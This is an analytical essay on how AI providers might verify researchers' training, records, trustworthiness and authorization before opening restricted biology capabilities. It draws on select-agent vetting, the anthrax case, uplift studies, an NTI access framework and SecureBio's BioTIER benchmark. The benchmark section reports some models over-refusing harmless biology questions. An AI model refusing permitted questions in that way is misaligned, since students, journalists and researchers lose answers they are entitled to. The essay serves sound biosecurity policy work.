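Training in the safe handling of dangerous biology covers both biosafety, which aims to prevent accidents such as spills and laboratory infections, and biosecurity, which aims to prevent theft, misuse and deliberate release. People often confuse the two, but a researcher can be excellent at one and ignorant of the other.

CITI Program's *Biosafety and Biosecurity (BSS) Comprehensive* lists separate courses on topics including basic biosafety, protective equipment, dual-use research, select agents and bioterrorism, and laboratory biosecurity. Learners get a certificate for each course they complete. A training claim should name the course, because "CITI trained" could mean that someone has studied how to prevent deliberate misuse or only how to clean up a spill.

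A CITI record contains limited information. According to the University of California, San Francisco, it shows the passing score, the learner's score, the start and completion dates and sometimes an expiry date. The institution chooses the passing score and the expiry date. Portland State requires 80% across the whole course and lets learners repeat a module and its quiz for a better score, while Brandeis requires 85% on all modules. Brandeis accepts the training for five years, and James Madison University for up to three. People who buy a course for themselves get a completion report valid for one year, according to CITI Program.

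The same course could therefore be current at one university and out of date at another. An issuer should record the course, score and completion date, and let each provider decide how recent the training must be. James Madison University already applies its own limit, letting newcomers transfer a course they completed elsewhere within the past three years.

The record is also poor evidence of employment, even though it names an institution. Portland State says anyone can create a CITI account and affiliate with the university, because outside collaborators need the training too.

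A certificate also does not always show that someone can do the work. CITI says that its certificate for a course on shipping biological materials does not certify competency or full compliance with the regulations, and that employers remain responsible for the rest of the training. This disclaimer covers only the shipping course, but an online quiz can hardly show whether someone works safely at the bench.

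### Whether the training changes what people do

The evidence that biosafety training improves conduct is encouraging but weak. *Measuring training effectiveness of laboratory biosafety program* evaluates courses that a centre in Johannesburg gave between 2008 and 2014 to 402 people from 22 countries, mostly for laboratories that diagnose HIV and tuberculosis. In 2015 the evaluators asked participants about safety practices in their workplaces six months before and six months after the course. The share of positive answers was 50% for the earlier point and 84% for the later one, with gains in safety policies, management engagement, safety programmes and the assessment of safety practices.

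Only 81 people replied, about one in five, and those whose laboratories had improved may have been more willing to answer. Respondents were reporting on themselves, and some were recalling events from up to seven years earlier. Many of these laboratories were also receiving money and attention at the time, so without a comparison group it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the course. The true effect is probably positive but smaller than 34 percentage points.

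Knowing the rules does not guarantee following them. *Healthcare waste management knowledge, attitudes and practices of laboratory workers*, a study at a regional hospital in Lesotho, found that workers' knowledge and positive attitudes did not always lead to good waste handling. In *Practice and experience in the teaching system of clinical pharmacy laboratory*, 38 trainees rated their own biosafety training. Twenty-five felt much more aware of safety afterwards, and 21 said they strictly followed the laboratory's rules, but only eight thought they could handle an emergency perfectly. The group is small, but its answers fit the common-sense view that a course raises awareness more easily than it builds skill.

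All three concern accidents or everyday safety. None measured whether training makes deliberate misuse less likely, which would be very hard to study because deliberate misuse is so rare.

### Why training is not evidence of intent

A person who wants to cause harm can pass a biosafety course as easily as anyone else, because the course only tests whether people know the rules, and someone who knows them may still plan to break them. Competence can even increase the risk, since a skilled person can do more with dangerous information. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) suggests that AI providers could use government certifications for handling dangerous pathogens as evidence when deciding who gets access to high-risk content. These certifications may involve much more than a course, including checks on the person, so a provider would need to know what the certifying body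 examined. If it examined only laboratory skill, the certificate would be good evidence that the holder is unlikely to have an accident, but no evidence about the holder's aims.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which considers how authorities could check that AI researchers obey limits on dangerous work, makes a similar distinction between training and verification. It recommends teaching researchers the rules, the penalties and how to report violations, but does not count this as verification in its own right. It also mentions the US industrial security programme, which requires contractors' employees to complete insider-threat training in addition to, not instead of, getting a security clearance.

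Training is still useful in an access decision. Most researchers mean well, and a course on dual-use research could keep them from publishing a risky detail or passing a model's output to someone who should not have it. Trained researchers can also less easily claim they didn't know the rules, and they are more likely to notice and report a colleague's violation. A provider might reasonably require a recent biosecurity course for some functions without monitoring the people who take it any less closely.

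### Researchers without a well-known institution

A system built on affiliation and certificates favours scientists at large, wealthy universities. An independent researcher has no employer to vouch for her. A new company may have no biosafety committee or compliance record. A laboratory in a poorer country may not belong to a login federation, and Lloyd notes that journals increasingly receive work from institutions outside these federations. Several experts in *Effective Mitigations* warned that KYC could exclude some groups of users, and *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* lists fair access across countries among its unsolved problems.

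Training has its own barriers. CITI's combined biosafety and biosecurity series is available only in English and costs a non-profit institution $1,080 a year per site, on top of an organisational subscription. A provider that recognised only CITI certificates would also overlook people who trained elsewhere, such as the 402 who attended the courses in Johannesburg.

Feldman and colleagues reply that this exclusion is partly deliberate. They see little reason for someone who has no institution and is not doing cutting-edge biology to have independent access to tools that could help design a pandemic agent, just as such a person should not work unsupervised with live pathogens. They add that most designs have little practical use until someone tests them in a laboratory, which usually requires an institution or a formal collaboration. This argument is persuasive for the most dangerous functions,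 but much less so for the vaccine, diagnostic and drug work that ordinary filters also catch. It also does not help a real laboratory that hosts have never heard of.

Sponsorship would help some of these people, but it favours the well connected. Feldman and colleagues also suggest that an institution's refusal to sponsor someone signals risk, but institutions would often refuse for other reasons. An indemnity clause, for example, gives a university lawyer good reason to refuse a stranger, however honest. Hosts should give refusals little weight unless the institution explains them.

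Academic publishers have worked on the same problem. In *New digital identity framework aims to strengthen research integrity in scholarly publishing*, STM, the publishers' international association, recommends alternative routes for researchers who lack the usual evidence. Northover's *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* separates three things a publisher wants: proof of identity, evidence of academic work and a route to accountability. The methods he lists include passport checks, a phone or video call, and records in ORCID, a registry that gives each researcher a permanent identifier. He distinguishes ORCID entries confirmed by an organisation from those that researchers make about themselves.

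Publishers can use lighter checks than AI providers can. Lloyd says that most publishing fraud comes from businesses that create fake researchers in bulk, so a small extra cost per identity can make the trade unprofitable. A person seeking help with a weapon needs only one account and may go to considerable trouble to get it. An alternative route into restricted biology can therefore accept different documents, but they should give the provider as much confidence as the usual ones.

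An independent virologist can prove her identity with a passport, just as a professor can. She could give evidence of her work through a laboratory lease, a licence from a national regulator, a grant, or colleagues who agree to speak to a reviewer. A course from a national or regional training centre could replace CITI's. Accountability is harder to establish because no employer oversees her. A provider might compensate by monitoring her more closely or giving her access to fewer functions, and could relax these terms as she builds a record.

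A person has to read this kind of evidence, since no automatic check will recognise a letter from a health ministry or judge whether a small laboratory is real. Reviewers are expensive, and they may be more suspicious of unfamiliar countries than the evidence warrants. Feldman and colleagues leave review times and appeals to each host. Providers should at least publish their review times and appeals process, because a six-month wait is not much better than a refusal for a two-person laboratory on a one-year grant.

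## What a judgement of trustworthiness is worth

A provider that has confirmed the virologist's identity, post and training still knows little about what she might do with a restricted function. An issuer could try to fill the gap with a claim that she is trustworthy. People use that word for at least three different findings:

- A clean record: someone searched official records and found nothing that disqualifies her.
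- Assessed reliability: someone examined her history and conduct, judged her reliable, and keeps checking.
- A character reference: people who have worked with her say that she is honest and careful.

If a credential contained only the word "trustworthy", an AI provider couldn't tell which of these the issuer meant. American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens have relied on all three for years, and their experience is a useful guide to what a provider could learn from each.

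### A clean record

In the United States, a person must pass a security risk assessment before a laboratory can give them access to select agents, the pathogens and toxins the government controls most tightly. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* describes the assessment as an electronic records check. The applicant sends the FBI a form and fingerprints. According to the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024), analysts then search criminal, immigration, military, mental-health and counter-terrorism records, along with Canadian police data. They decide whether the person falls into a prohibited category, and a federal health or agriculture agency then grants or denies access.

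Most of the prohibited categories are legal facts. They cover people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, people under indictment for one, fugitives, unlawful drug users, people in the country illegally, people committed to a mental institution by an authority, and people with a dishonourable discharge. They also cover citizens of countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. A few categories depend on suspicion, such as when a federal agency reasonably suspects someone of terrorism or of acting for a foreign power.

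A records check involves no interviews with colleagues, psychological test or drug test. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) called the lack of a credit check an obvious omission, but advised against adding one because no particular level of debt marks a security risk. Voluntary treatment for depression or bipolar disorder does not disqualify anyone. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* says the rules are meant to keep select agents from people who "might intend to misuse them", but someone with that intention and no record would pass.

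By July 2024 the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments and restricted 500 people, about one in 177. A rate this low may not show that the system works, though the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, drew that conclusion from a similar rate. NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) took the low rate as a sign that institutions weed out unsuitable people beforehand, or that the prospect of the check deters them.

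The National Research Council interpreted much the same data more carefully. It counted 192 rejections in 31,349 applications and pointed out that a check that let dangerous people through could produce the same low number. Nobody knows how many dangerous people apply, so the rejection rate can't show how well the check catches them. The check also rejects people by mistake. Of 58 people who appealed, 22 won, and because appeals at the time could correct only factual errors, more than a tenth of all the rejections apparently rested on wrong information.

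This assessment already works a little like a portable credential. Each person keeps the same number when they change jobs, and a second laboratory can add someone approved elsewhere without a new assessment, though it must still put them on its own registration. The finding stays fairly current because it expires after at most three years (in 2009 it lasted five) and the FBI receives an automatic alert if someone on its list is arrested. But applicants must be physically in the United States, so a scientist in Nairobi could not get an assessment to use an AI model from there.

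The result is more useful to an AI provider when someone fails than when they pass. A terrorism suspect should not get access to restricted biology. A pass means only that the FBI found nothing on its list, which is true of nearly everyone who applies.

### Assessing reliability, and assessing it again

Personnel reliability programmes grew out of nuclear and chemical weapons work. They may include interviews with people who know the applicant, medical and psychological examinations, polygraph tests, credit checks and random drug tests. Afterwards, supervisors monitor staff, who report their own problems and any worrying behaviour by colleagues. A designated official certifies each person as reliable and periodically reviews the decision.

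In 2009 NSABB considered whether every laboratory with select agents should have such a programme. It heard from the Army, the Department of Energy and others that already ran one, and consulted intelligence officials and experts in psychological testing. It then listed the qualities it wanted in staff, including emotional stability, a good attitude to safety rules and a lack of vulnerability to coercion, and looked for ways to measure them.

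Some of these qualities proved extremely hard to measure objectively. The board was also unsure whether they predicted anything, because a stable and careful person might still be an insider threat. Psychological tests could detect major mental illness, but the board doubted that they could detect malevolent intent. It found little evidence that assessments beyond the FBI's check and ordinary hiring checks would identify insider threats, and no objective way to judge from the results whether someone was "reliable". It recommended against a national programme.

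The board also made that decision because it feared that heavy screening would push talented young scientists into other fields and move research abroad, which could leave the country less able to respond to an outbreak. It also suggested that isolating these researchers from their colleagues might increase the insider threat. The board had no better data for these predictions than it had for the tests.

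NSABB returned to the question in *Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability and Strengthening the Culture of Responsibility* (2011), after hearing from a member of the panel that had studied the suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks. It still advised against the general use of mental-health assessments, drug and alcohol tests, credit checks and polygraphs, but recommended that institutions run their own criminal checks. It also admitted that nobody can directly measure whether such precautions work, since success would mean fewer insider attacks and there are hardly any to count.

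A lack of evidence that a test works does not show that it fails, and no trial could be large enough to find out. Evidence is also limited for the board's preferred remedy, engaged leaders and close-knit teams, which rests mainly on the opinions of people the board consulted. The case for that remedy is that it costs little and makes laboratories safer in any event.

For the most dangerous select agents, called Tier 1, the government has since gone further than the board advised for laboratories in general. Laboratories must assess each person's suitability before giving them access and continue to do so afterwards. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* (2022) recommends looking at the "whole person", including work history, minor offences, professional licences and what referees say about honesty, judgement and conflicting loyalties. Being open about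 an old offence may count in a person's favour, and concealing one counts against them.

The guidance describes three kinds of insider: one who joins a laboratory to steal from it, one who gives way to threats or manipulation, and one who has a legitimate job but misuses the material after a major life event. No check at the time of hiring can detect the third kind, because the event has not happened yet, so continued assessment is the most valuable part of the scheme.

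It is also the hardest part to carry over to an AI provider. Each laboratory designs its own assessment, so "suitable" at one may mean more than it does at another. The finding also depends on people who see the researcher regularly. If the virologist leaves, a credential that still called her reliable would be relying on supervision that had ended. An issuer could honestly state only that a named laboratory was assessing her on a given date.

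### What colleagues can say

Colleagues often know things that aren't in any database. They may have seen the virologist admit a mistake, or hide one. NSABB therefore put much more faith in references than in tests, and strongly urged employers to give candid ones. It advised recruiters to speak to referees, including the current supervisor, because a conversation can reveal doubts that a letter omits. It also wanted recruiters to ask specifically about reliability and past biosecurity problems.

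Putting a reference into a credential removes many of these advantages. The provider cannot ask a follow-up question or hear a hesitation, and the referee cannot know which functions the holder will later request. A supervisor who says that the virologist is careful with samples may never have considered whether she should have an AI tool that designs proteins. Referees may also be kind because they like the person, fear a lawsuit, or want a difficult colleague to move on. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* on suitability recommends that the official who judges a person ideally be outside that person's chain of supervision. By that standard, a laboratory head who needs a postdoc's results can give evidence about the postdoc but ideally should not judge their suitability.

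Colleagues may be most useful once a researcher has access. The National Research Council reviewed studies of espionage, workplace violence and terrorism and concluded that spontaneous attacks are rare. Most attackers move gradually from idea to action and give signs that trained colleagues can notice. Those studies mostly looked back at people who had already committed such acts, so they are less informative about how many harmless people show the same signs. NSABB acknowledged that students may hesitate to report a senior scientist, and wanted laboratories to tell students in advance whom to approach.

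An AI provider could ask an institution whether it has such a reporting system and ask it to promise to pass on serious concerns. That promise is worth more than praise because it commits the institution to act if its opinion of the researcher changes. It is also closer to vouching in the full sense, since an ordinary referee takes no responsibility for what happens next.

### An invented example of screening

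When almost all applicants are innocent, even a good screen flags mostly innocent people. As an invented example, suppose 100,000 researchers apply for access and ten of them are malicious. The screen catches 80% of the malicious applicants and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

The screen flags eight of the ten malicious applicants. It also flags 1% of the other 99,990, which is about 1,000 people. About one in 126 of the roughly 1,008 people flagged is therefore malicious. The screen clears 98,992 people, including the other two malicious applicants. The chance that an applicant is malicious is 1 in 10,000 before screening and about 1 in 49,500 once the screen has cleared them.

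A provider should want this improvement, because it cuts the risk per person by a factor of five and lets 99% of honest researchers through. But a flag is very weak evidence of malice. Refusing all 1,008 flagged people outright would turn away about 125 honest researchers for each malicious one, so a person should review each case more closely, and the applicant should be able to reply.

Clearance also changes less than it seems to. An unscreened researcher was already 99.99% likely to be honest, and a cleared one is about 99.998% likely to be. The screen removed eight dishonest people from a group that was almost entirely honest, but two of the 98,992 people it cleared are also dishonest and have the same access as the rest.

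The invented screen also performs better than the evidence supports. The National Research Council repeats a calculation for a fairly accurate polygraph test given to 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. If examiners set the test to catch eight spies, it also fails 1,598 loyal employees, about 16%. If they set it to fail only about 40 loyal employees, it misses eight of the ten spies. The table applies the 16% rate to the invented applicants and includes another screen that most malicious people pass because they have clean records and good manners.

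| Screen applied to 100,000 applicants, ten malicious | Honest people flagged | Malicious people cleared | Risk per cleared person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | About 1,000 | 2 | 1 in 49,500 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 16% | About 16,000 | 2 | 1 in 42,000 |
| Catches 30%, wrongly flags 1% | About 1,000 | 7 | 1 in 14,100 |

The bottom row is probably closest to a plain records check, since a person planning harm may have no record. In that row, clearance lowers the risk only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 14,100.

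Whether any of these figures is low enough depends on what access allows users to do. Two malicious users in 98,992, or about one in 49,500, is a negligible rate for a tool that could at worst waste laboratory supplies, but it may be too high for a function that could help someone start an epidemic, unless there are further safeguards.

A clearance can lead people to drop further safeguards. The National Research Council reports a warning from industrial psychologists that a firm might start testing applicants for honesty, remove its cameras, and end up with more theft. AI providers could make the same mistake. Suppose monitoring alone would stop nine of the ten malicious researchers. If the provider screens applicants and then stops monitoring those it clears, two get through instead of one. If it screens applicants and also monitors those it clears, and the safeguards fail independently,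 the expected number falls to 0.2.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and members of Congress. The Virtual Biosecurity Center reports that 22 people were infected and five died. After investigating for several years, the Justice Department concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked with anthrax at the US Army's main laboratory for infectious diseases. He died by suicide in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

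There are serious doubts about the FBI's conclusion that Ivins was responsible. A National Academies panel reviewed the biological, physical and chemical evidence and concluded that the science alone could not prove it (KUNC, 2011). The panel did not examine fingerprints, handwriting or his behaviour, so it neither cleared him nor rejected the FBI's conclusion. ProPublica reported that security was spotty and that many people had access to the anthrax, which makes his own access weaker evidence against him.

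A second panel, which a federal judge had authorised in 2009, reviewed Ivins's psychiatric records. Its nine members included psychiatrists, a toxicologist and two Red Cross officials. In March 2011 they found the FBI's case persuasive, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011). They said that his history of mental problems should have kept him from working with dangerous pathogens, and believed that the attacks could have been prevented. But investigators had already named Ivins and had compiled the files the panel used, and a defence lawyer could have challenged both at a trial.

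One of the panel's findings holds whether or not Ivins was guilty. CBS News' *Panel* reports that his psychiatric history never reached his employer because he left it off medical forms and background investigators did not follow up the clues he did give. One plain clue, according to emptywheel (2011), a blog critical of the panel, was that he had put question marks beside some of the questions on a form in 1987. The vetting relied on the applicant's own account and did not check it even when it was odd.

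The Army granted Ivins a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters, and did not have to reinvestigate such clearances periodically until 2009, according to CBS News. If the FBI was right about him, the Army cleared him after he had carried out the attack. It stopped his work with the strain in November 2007, after the FBI had raided his house, and barred him from all its laboratories in March 2008, after he failed to report an accident promptly. Both times the Army was responding to recent events, which a check at hiring could not have covered.

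A history of mental illness should not disqualify researchers. The National Research Council found little evidence that bioterrorists are more likely to have any particular psychiatric condition, and cited research describing terrorists as strikingly normal. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), the psychiatric panel did not offer a profile of bioterrorists, and none of its members thinks one exists. A blanket rule would exclude many harmless people and give others a reason to avoid treatment or, as Ivins did, to leave it off the form. It would be better to check what applicants say about themselves and to keep checking after they are approved.

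### The experts whom models could help most

Ivins, if he was the attacker, needed no AI model. He already had the skill and the material. That raises an awkward possibility for any system that opens restricted functions to qualified people, which runs as follows:

1. Causing mass harm with biology takes practical skill that most people lack.
2. A capable model supplies knowledge and advice, but someone has to judge the advice and carry it out.
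3. Skilled people can therefore get further with a model than beginners can.
4. Vetting admits skilled people and gives them the model with fewer filters.

If this is right, the people who pass vetting are unusually unlikely to be malicious, but any who are malicious would be unusually dangerous.

Evidence on uplift, the improvement a person gets from using a model, gives the argument some support. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), biologists with doctoral-level training scored 0.64 on a high-risk planning exercise with a model, against 0.37 with only the internet. The trial had 33 participants, and the judges were not convinced that even the best plans would fully work. In a 2024 trial of 50 experts and 50 students, OpenAI gave about half of each group, chosen at random, access to GPT-4, while the rest had only the internet. Experts with the model scored 0.88 points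 out of ten higher on accuracy than those without it, and students with it scored 0.25 higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and today's models are far stronger.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with a model answered about four times as accurately as novices without one. The benefit was less clear in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices a set of laboratory tasks. Those with a model did about 1.4 times as well as those with only the internet, but the difference could have been chance. Few people in either group completed the whole workflow: about 5% with a model and 7% with only the internet.

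So the argument's third step is plausible, but the trials do not prove it. Beginners may gain proportionally more because they start from almost nothing, while experts end up closer to being able to do serious harm. For misuse, the ability people end up with matters more than how much they gained. The obvious test is a trial of experts in a real laboratory, but none appears to have been published. The trials of planning also come mainly from the companies that sell the models.

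A good reply is that experts need the least help to do harm, so a model may add little to what a malicious expert could already do. Nearly all experts also want access for legitimate work, and they are the most able to turn a model's advice into a vaccine. Refusing them would give up most of the benefit to guard against a tiny number of people, some of whom could do harm without the model.

The disagreement depends on how much more harm a malicious expert could do with the less restricted model than with the public version. In the invented screen, clearance cut the chance of malice by a factor of five. Granting access therefore raises the risk per researcher if the less restricted model would allow more than five times the harm, and lowers it if the model would add only a little. Nobody has measured that ratio, and it surely differs from one function to another, so a provider should not treat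 a person's clearance as equally reassuring for every tool it offers.

### Whether to claim trustworthiness at all

The best reason to keep a trustworthiness claim is that judging people takes context. A supervisor or suitability official can weigh an old arrest against ten good years, while an AI company reading a list of facts might see only the arrest. A single verdict also protects privacy. The virologist should not have to show several companies her medical history, her debts or the reason for a difficult year, and an issuer that has seen them in confidence can report its conclusion without revealing them. Someone also has to take responsibility for the judgement. If every provider made its own, researchers would face several secret verdicts with no obvious way to appeal.

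However, nobody has a reliable method for judging trustworthiness. NSABB had trouble turning test results into a finding of reliability, and an issuer's signature would not solve that problem. Two issuers could use the word "trustworthy" after very different checks, and a provider could not compare their judgements. The word also implies that a researcher will act responsibly in any situation, when the issuer may have known them only in one laboratory, under supervision. Researchers without the claim could come to look suspect simply because no institution had assessed them.

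The case against is stronger, mainly because most of what the claim is good for survives without the word. The issuer can state the result of a particular check and leave the forecast to the provider. For the virologist, the credential might say:

- The FBI found no disqualifying record under the select agent rules on 3 March, and its approval is still in force.
- Her university assesses her under its Tier 1 suitability programme, and last reviewed her in May.
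- Her head of department has supervised her for four years, has no unresolved concerns about her conduct, and will answer a provider's questions.

In each case, the institution keeps the private details. The second statement still contains a judgement, but the provider can see who made it, under which programme and how recently, and can find out what that programme involves. The third gives the provider someone to call, which is much closer to the kind of reference NSABB recommended than a signed label such as "trustworthy" would be. A researcher outside the United States would need equivalent statements from her own country's authorities, and some countries may have nothing comparable.

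Issuers would also have to decide what a provider sees when one of these statements lapses. NSABB recommended that staff be able to step back from dangerous work during a bereavement or other hard time without stigma or punishment. If the virologist stepped back, her university might suspend her suitability statement for a few months. If a provider then treated the suspension as an accusation, her colleagues would learn never to ask for a break. The credential should therefore show only that the statement is not current. If the university has a serious concern about misuse, it should contact the provider directly.

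## What it means to authorize a researcher for a capability tier

Even if the claims about the virologist's identity, post, training and record are accurate, someone still has to decide that she may use a capability. An authorization claim records that decision. An attribute claim only has to be accurate, but an authorization claim must also come from an issuer with the right to make the decision.

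A researcher's university knows better than anyone whether it employs her, and the answer is the same whether OpenAI, Anthropic or a scientific journal asks. But the university can't authorize her to use Mythos 5.1 for virology, because Anthropic runs the model. If the university signed a statement that she may use it, Anthropic could treat the statement only as a recommendation, even if the signature were genuine and the review behind it thorough.

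If the virologist leaves the university, the claim that she works there becomes false at once, but a decision to give her access stays in force until it expires or someone withdraws it, even if the reasons for it no longer hold. To guard against outdated access, OpenAI requires customers to report changes and keeps the power to suspend access.

The organization that decides on access can leave the vetting to others. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, describe a US national laboratory that builds biodefence tools with outside partners. Its funders generally determine whom to vet, and the laboratory does the vetting. At another national laboratory, a group built a detailed model of how epidemics would spread in the United States, and its government sponsor told it to restrict access. The group thought that decision would have been much harder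 to make alone. A portable credential could divide the work in a similar way, with issuers supplying facts about a researcher and the provider deciding what access those facts justify.

### Four risk levels and two kinds of access

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), drawing on interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts. It covers biological AI tools, which are trained on biological data to make predictions or designs, but not general chatbots. They offer the details as guidance for developers to adapt.

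They sort tools into four levels by how much each could help someone cause harm, and distinguish two ways of giving access. A developer can hand over the full model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), or offer hosted access, keeping the model on its own computers and letting people send requests through an application programming interface (API).

Whether a researcher gets the full model or uses one hosted by the developer matters because anyone with the full model can run it unobserved, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer cannot get it back. A developer that hosts the model can watch for unusual patterns of use, screen requests and refuse some of them.

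| Risk level | Example tool | Who may use it through an API | Who may have the full model | Passing the model on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone | An open-source licence may be enough |
| 2, low | Broad model of many proteins or genomes, untested in the laboratory | Anyone | Identifiable, legitimate users | Only to other identifiable, legitimate users |
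| 3, medium | Designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy | Identifiable, legitimate users | The same, with a reason to access the tool | Not allowed |
| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason | The same, with a specific project that requires the tool | Not allowed |

From level 2 up, hosting a tool lowers the requirement by one step. Carter and Butchello think this improves fairness as well as security. Many laboratories lack the expertise and computing power to run a full model, so an API can reach more people than an open download.

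To assign a tool to a level, a developer first considers how far someone could misuse it. Carter and Butchello list scenarios for eight kinds of tool, from protein engineering to the automation of experiments. The level can also rise if the tool was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or can work across many organisms. No single factor determines the level, since the level 3 example probably works for only one virus even though the level 2 example works across many domains of life.

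There is no established method for assigning the levels, as Carter and Butchello note, and the organisations they interviewed had mostly judged their own tools case by case with little guidance. If two developers built similar gene-therapy models and rated them level 2 and level 3, anyone could use the first through an API, while users of the second would have to prove their affiliation. Approval for level 3 therefore means little unless one also knows who set the level.

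Many tools also have no managed access, and an authorization claim is irrelevant to a tool that anyone can already download. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

### The checks behind each class of user

Carter and Butchello suggest practical checks for each class, and each class adds to the one before:

- Identifiable, legitimate users: an automated check of an email address or phone number, and a check that the person belongs to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools. An institutional email address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation can support this.
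- Users with a reason to access the tool: a firmer identity check, such as a video call or government identification, and evidence that the person belongs to the scientific community, such as publications or a company with a relevant mission. They should also complete training on preventing misuse of these tools, if a course exists.
- Users with a specific project: documents showing a legitimate project, such as a grant, evidence of institutional support or oversight, or confirmation from someone else at the institution who knows the plans.

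An emailed code and a university address would be enough to enter the first class. That is the weakest affiliation evidence there is, and less than NIST requires at its lowest identity level. It may be adequate for a hosted tool with good monitoring, but the term "verified user" would overstate what had been checked.

The second class's name is misleading because most of its checks establish who the person is and whether they work in science. The developer considers a reasonable explanation only when the other evidence is not satisfactory. A professor of virology could pass without saying what she wants the tool for. A developer that cares about the reason should ask for it and record the answer.

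Companies that make DNA to order go further. When an order resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, they often ask for documents proving that the customer's institution is legitimate and for approval signed by its biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello justify lighter checks for AI tools by arguing that software supplies no physical material. They add that a tool connected to laboratory robots may need more oversight, so connecting a tool to equipment could change who should have access to it even if the model stays the same.

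They also treat the checks as aids to judgement, and one expert they interviewed wanted a human rather than software to evaluate what users provide. Small developers may struggle to do this. Even simple registration is hard to maintain at an institution with high staff turnover, and the higher levels need people who can assess a grant or a project plan.

### How the virologist's standing changes

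Suppose the virologist wants to use the level 3 gene-therapy model from the table. It designs versions of a harmless carrier virus that can get past patients' existing immunity, which would otherwise stop the treatment from working.

A researcher who wants to use a model through an API needs only to be identifiable and legitimate, so her university address and a phone number might be enough. After a month, she wants to run the model on her own computers. The developer should check her identity more thoroughly, look at her publications, ask her to take the training and have her agree not to share the model. Her first approval does not cover this request, even though she has the same job and is asking for the same model.

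Next she asks for a level 4 model trained on dangerous pathogens. The checks she passed for the gene-therapy weights would be enough for her to use this model through an API. To download it, she would also need to show that she has a specific project, since a general interest in vaccines would not be enough.

The framework has eight combinations of risk level and kind of access. Three are open to anyone, two require basic identity and affiliation checks, two require firmer checks, and only one, the full model at level 4, requires a specific project. A portable credential could therefore carry much of the evidence for seven of the eight, which is a good argument for having one. It could not show which combination a researcher is requesting or which risk level the developer has assigned to the tool.

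The effect of an expiry date also depends on the kind of access. If the virologist's approval for hosted access ends on 30 June, the developer can close her account that night. If she has downloaded the weights, the developer can only stop her from downloading them again. Her licence may require her to delete her copy, but the developer has to trust that she does. An authorization claim should state the kind of access, and a provider should be slower to approve access that it cannot revoke.

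### Content that no credential should open

In Carter and Butchello's framework, it is possible to qualify for any tool, even at level 4. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, instead bases its benchmark *BioTIER* on the premise that some answers are so dangerous that models should refuse to give them to anyone.

The benchmark has 542 prompts. Fifteen specialists with doctorates in fields such as virology and microbiology wrote them by hand, and each prompt had to win consensus approval through three rounds of expert review. The prompts fall into three sets:

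- Catastrophe Avoidance, 249 prompts: the most dangerous and narrowest topics, such as how to obtain high-risk live pathogens. Models should refuse these to everyone.
- Biomedical Dual-Use, 149 prompts: research knowledge with notable potential for misuse, such as general methods of engineering viruses. Models should refuse these to the public and answer verified scientists who work under institutional oversight.
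- Related Biology, 144 prompts: harmless biology, including general questions about risky subjects. Models should always answer these.

SecureBio ran all the prompts on 52 models from ten developers, ten times each. Unless the provider's own filter blocked the request, three other models judged by majority vote whether the answer contained what the user had asked for. All three agreed on about 96% of the answers they graded.

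On the 398 prompts that models should refuse when they come from the public, scores ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Anthropic's larger models did best, led by Claude Sonnet 4.6. xAI's Grok 4.20 and OpenAI's o3-pro scored lower, at 80.2% and 76.1%. The best model with downloadable weights scored 47.1%. Most of the low-scoring models were older, smaller or open-weight.

Strictness led some models to refuse harmless questions. Most models answered more than 98% of these questions, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 78.7%. Most of the questions they wrongly refused were close to dangerous topics. A researcher credential is the wrong remedy, because students and journalists should get these answers too. Developers need better filters for harmless questions, and they should reserve verification for questions where the decision to answer depends on who is asking.

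The test uses single questions, covers only English, and does not measure whether an answer was accurate or useful. Several AI firms helped fund its development, though SecureBio says funders had no role in the prompts or the analysis. SecureBio also concedes that the experts' line between dangerous and acceptable involves subjective judgement.

The main score applies only to the public. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the Beam model 64.6% on the refusal prompts, second among 13 models tested, and notes that the benchmark assumes a policy for general users. A model that followed SecureBio's recommendations exactly for a verified virologist would refuse the 249 catastrophic prompts and answer the 149 dual-use ones, scoring about 63%. A model could therefore get nearly the same score by being too permissive with the public or by treating a verified scientist correctly. Providers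 with verified tiers should test each tier separately, because a single average won't show whether the model still refuses the catastrophic prompts.

If SecureBio is right about that top set, no credential should unlock it. The model should still refuse the virologist even with an in-person identity check, a clean FBI record and a current suitability assessment. A better claim from the issuer would not help, because the provider has decided to withhold the content regardless of the evidence. OpenAI's earlier special access programme set a similar limit on weaponization output.

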